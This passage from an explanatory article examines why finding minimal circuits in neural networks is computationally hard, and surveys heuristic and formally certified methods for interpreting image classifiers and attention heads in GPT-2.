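x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂ ⊕ x₂

where ⊕ is 1 if exactly one of its two terms is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, and the duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. The first five components together are quasi-minimal, because the circuit breaks without the first. In the circuit made of the first three, removing any one component breaks it, but removing the second and third together does not. The second and fourth form a circuit from which nothing can be removed. Yet the first component alone also gives x₂. Someone who found the pair would tell a different story about this network from someone who found the single component, and both circuits are correct on every input.

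### Hard cases and trained networks

These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, but a fast method may still work for a particular one. The proofs use networks with weights chosen to encode a puzzle, and training may never produce anything like them.

Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that hardness should not stop people from trying to interpret networks. Trained networks might have helpful structure, such as many redundant circuits, which would make one of them easier to find but would also mean more competing explanations. They think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are not easy to interpret in general, because existing methods often disagree or find circuits that fail on new inputs.

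They also offer an explanation for the mixed record of these methods. One popular program removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on behaviour. Because it is fast, it probably can't find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This would explain why some circuits look good in some tests but turn out to contain unnecessary parts in others.

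Wäldchen and colleagues are more pessimistic about simple restrictions. Their hard cases fit into networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights, so any guarantee would have to rely on subtler properties of trained networks, which nobody understands well enough yet. For now, they recommend heuristics (methods without a guarantee) together with thorough numerical tests. In a companion paper, their own heuristic was better than widely used alternatives at finding small relevant sets in image classifiers.

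Heuristics can solve some NP-hard problems in practice. Satisfiability solvers handle many large formulas, and one can efficiently translate the search for a small circuit that suffices for a given input into such a formula. Finding a small circuit that suffices for every possible input belongs to a class believed to be harder, and has no such translation unless the two classes are the same.

Valiant considers a heuristic principled if we can define exactly what we want and have reason to believe that we can't have it in every case. Label searches can meet this standard. The goal can be a stated precision and recall on D, and the hardness results explain why no method always reaches the best score. Finding a label by guesswork doesn't make it less accurate, because a fresh sample tests it as well as any other label. The labeller usually can't know whether a much better label exists.

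### Proofs on bounded sets of inputs

One can try to prove a claim for every input close to a known one, which covers more than testing a sample but less than checking all of X. Hadad and colleagues do this for circuits in image networks. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same picture, then use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance on any picture whose pixels differ only slightly from a given one. Starting with the whole network, their program removes one component at a time and leaves it out only if the proof still succeeds.

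On handwritten digits, circuits chosen by testing sample inputs stayed within the tolerance over the whole neighbourhood in 19.2% of cases. The proven circuits did so in every case, by construction. They were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, but finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it took about 50 minutes. The networks came mostly from benchmarks for verifiers and are tiny compared with current language models. Hadad and colleagues say verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

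*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the circuit a method finds will stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This protects against unstable explanations, but it does not prove that the circuit behaves like the network on new inputs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest networks so far. It studies models ranging from one with 1,218 parameters to GPT-2 small (124 million) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). It focuses on attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. A head gives the tokens weights that add up to 1. A typical claim is that one token keeps the largest weight under all small changes to the numbers that represent the sentence.

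Knowing that the weights add up to 1 makes more proofs possible. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the first two could both be 0.5. But the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3. The first token therefore always has the largest weight.

Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, that respond to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences with a repeated name. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could prove that head 0.10 kept its main target in every sentence, but they could prove this for head 0.1 in only 1.7% of the sentences. A proof can fail even if the head keeps its target, because the calculated ranges may be too wide.

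These proofs are complete only for the first layer. For deeper layers, the method estimates part of the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, which is good evidence but not a proof. In GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1% of cases, and the search for counterexamples put the upper limit at 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

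The neighbourhoods are also very small. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest real token change, by Zhang and colleagues' calibration. The neighbourhood of a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, so a proof about that neighbourhood adds nothing to an estimate of how the head behaves on D.

They also tried larger sets, each spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, on a small model called BERT-tiny. Two heads that had looked the same in the tiny neighbourhoods now differed. One kept its main target in 43 to 57% of cases, depending on the set, and the other in 0 to 57%. Anyone can check the five real sentences by running the model five times, so the proof adds only the mixtures between them. No user can type these mixtures, though someone who edits the model's internal values might produce them.
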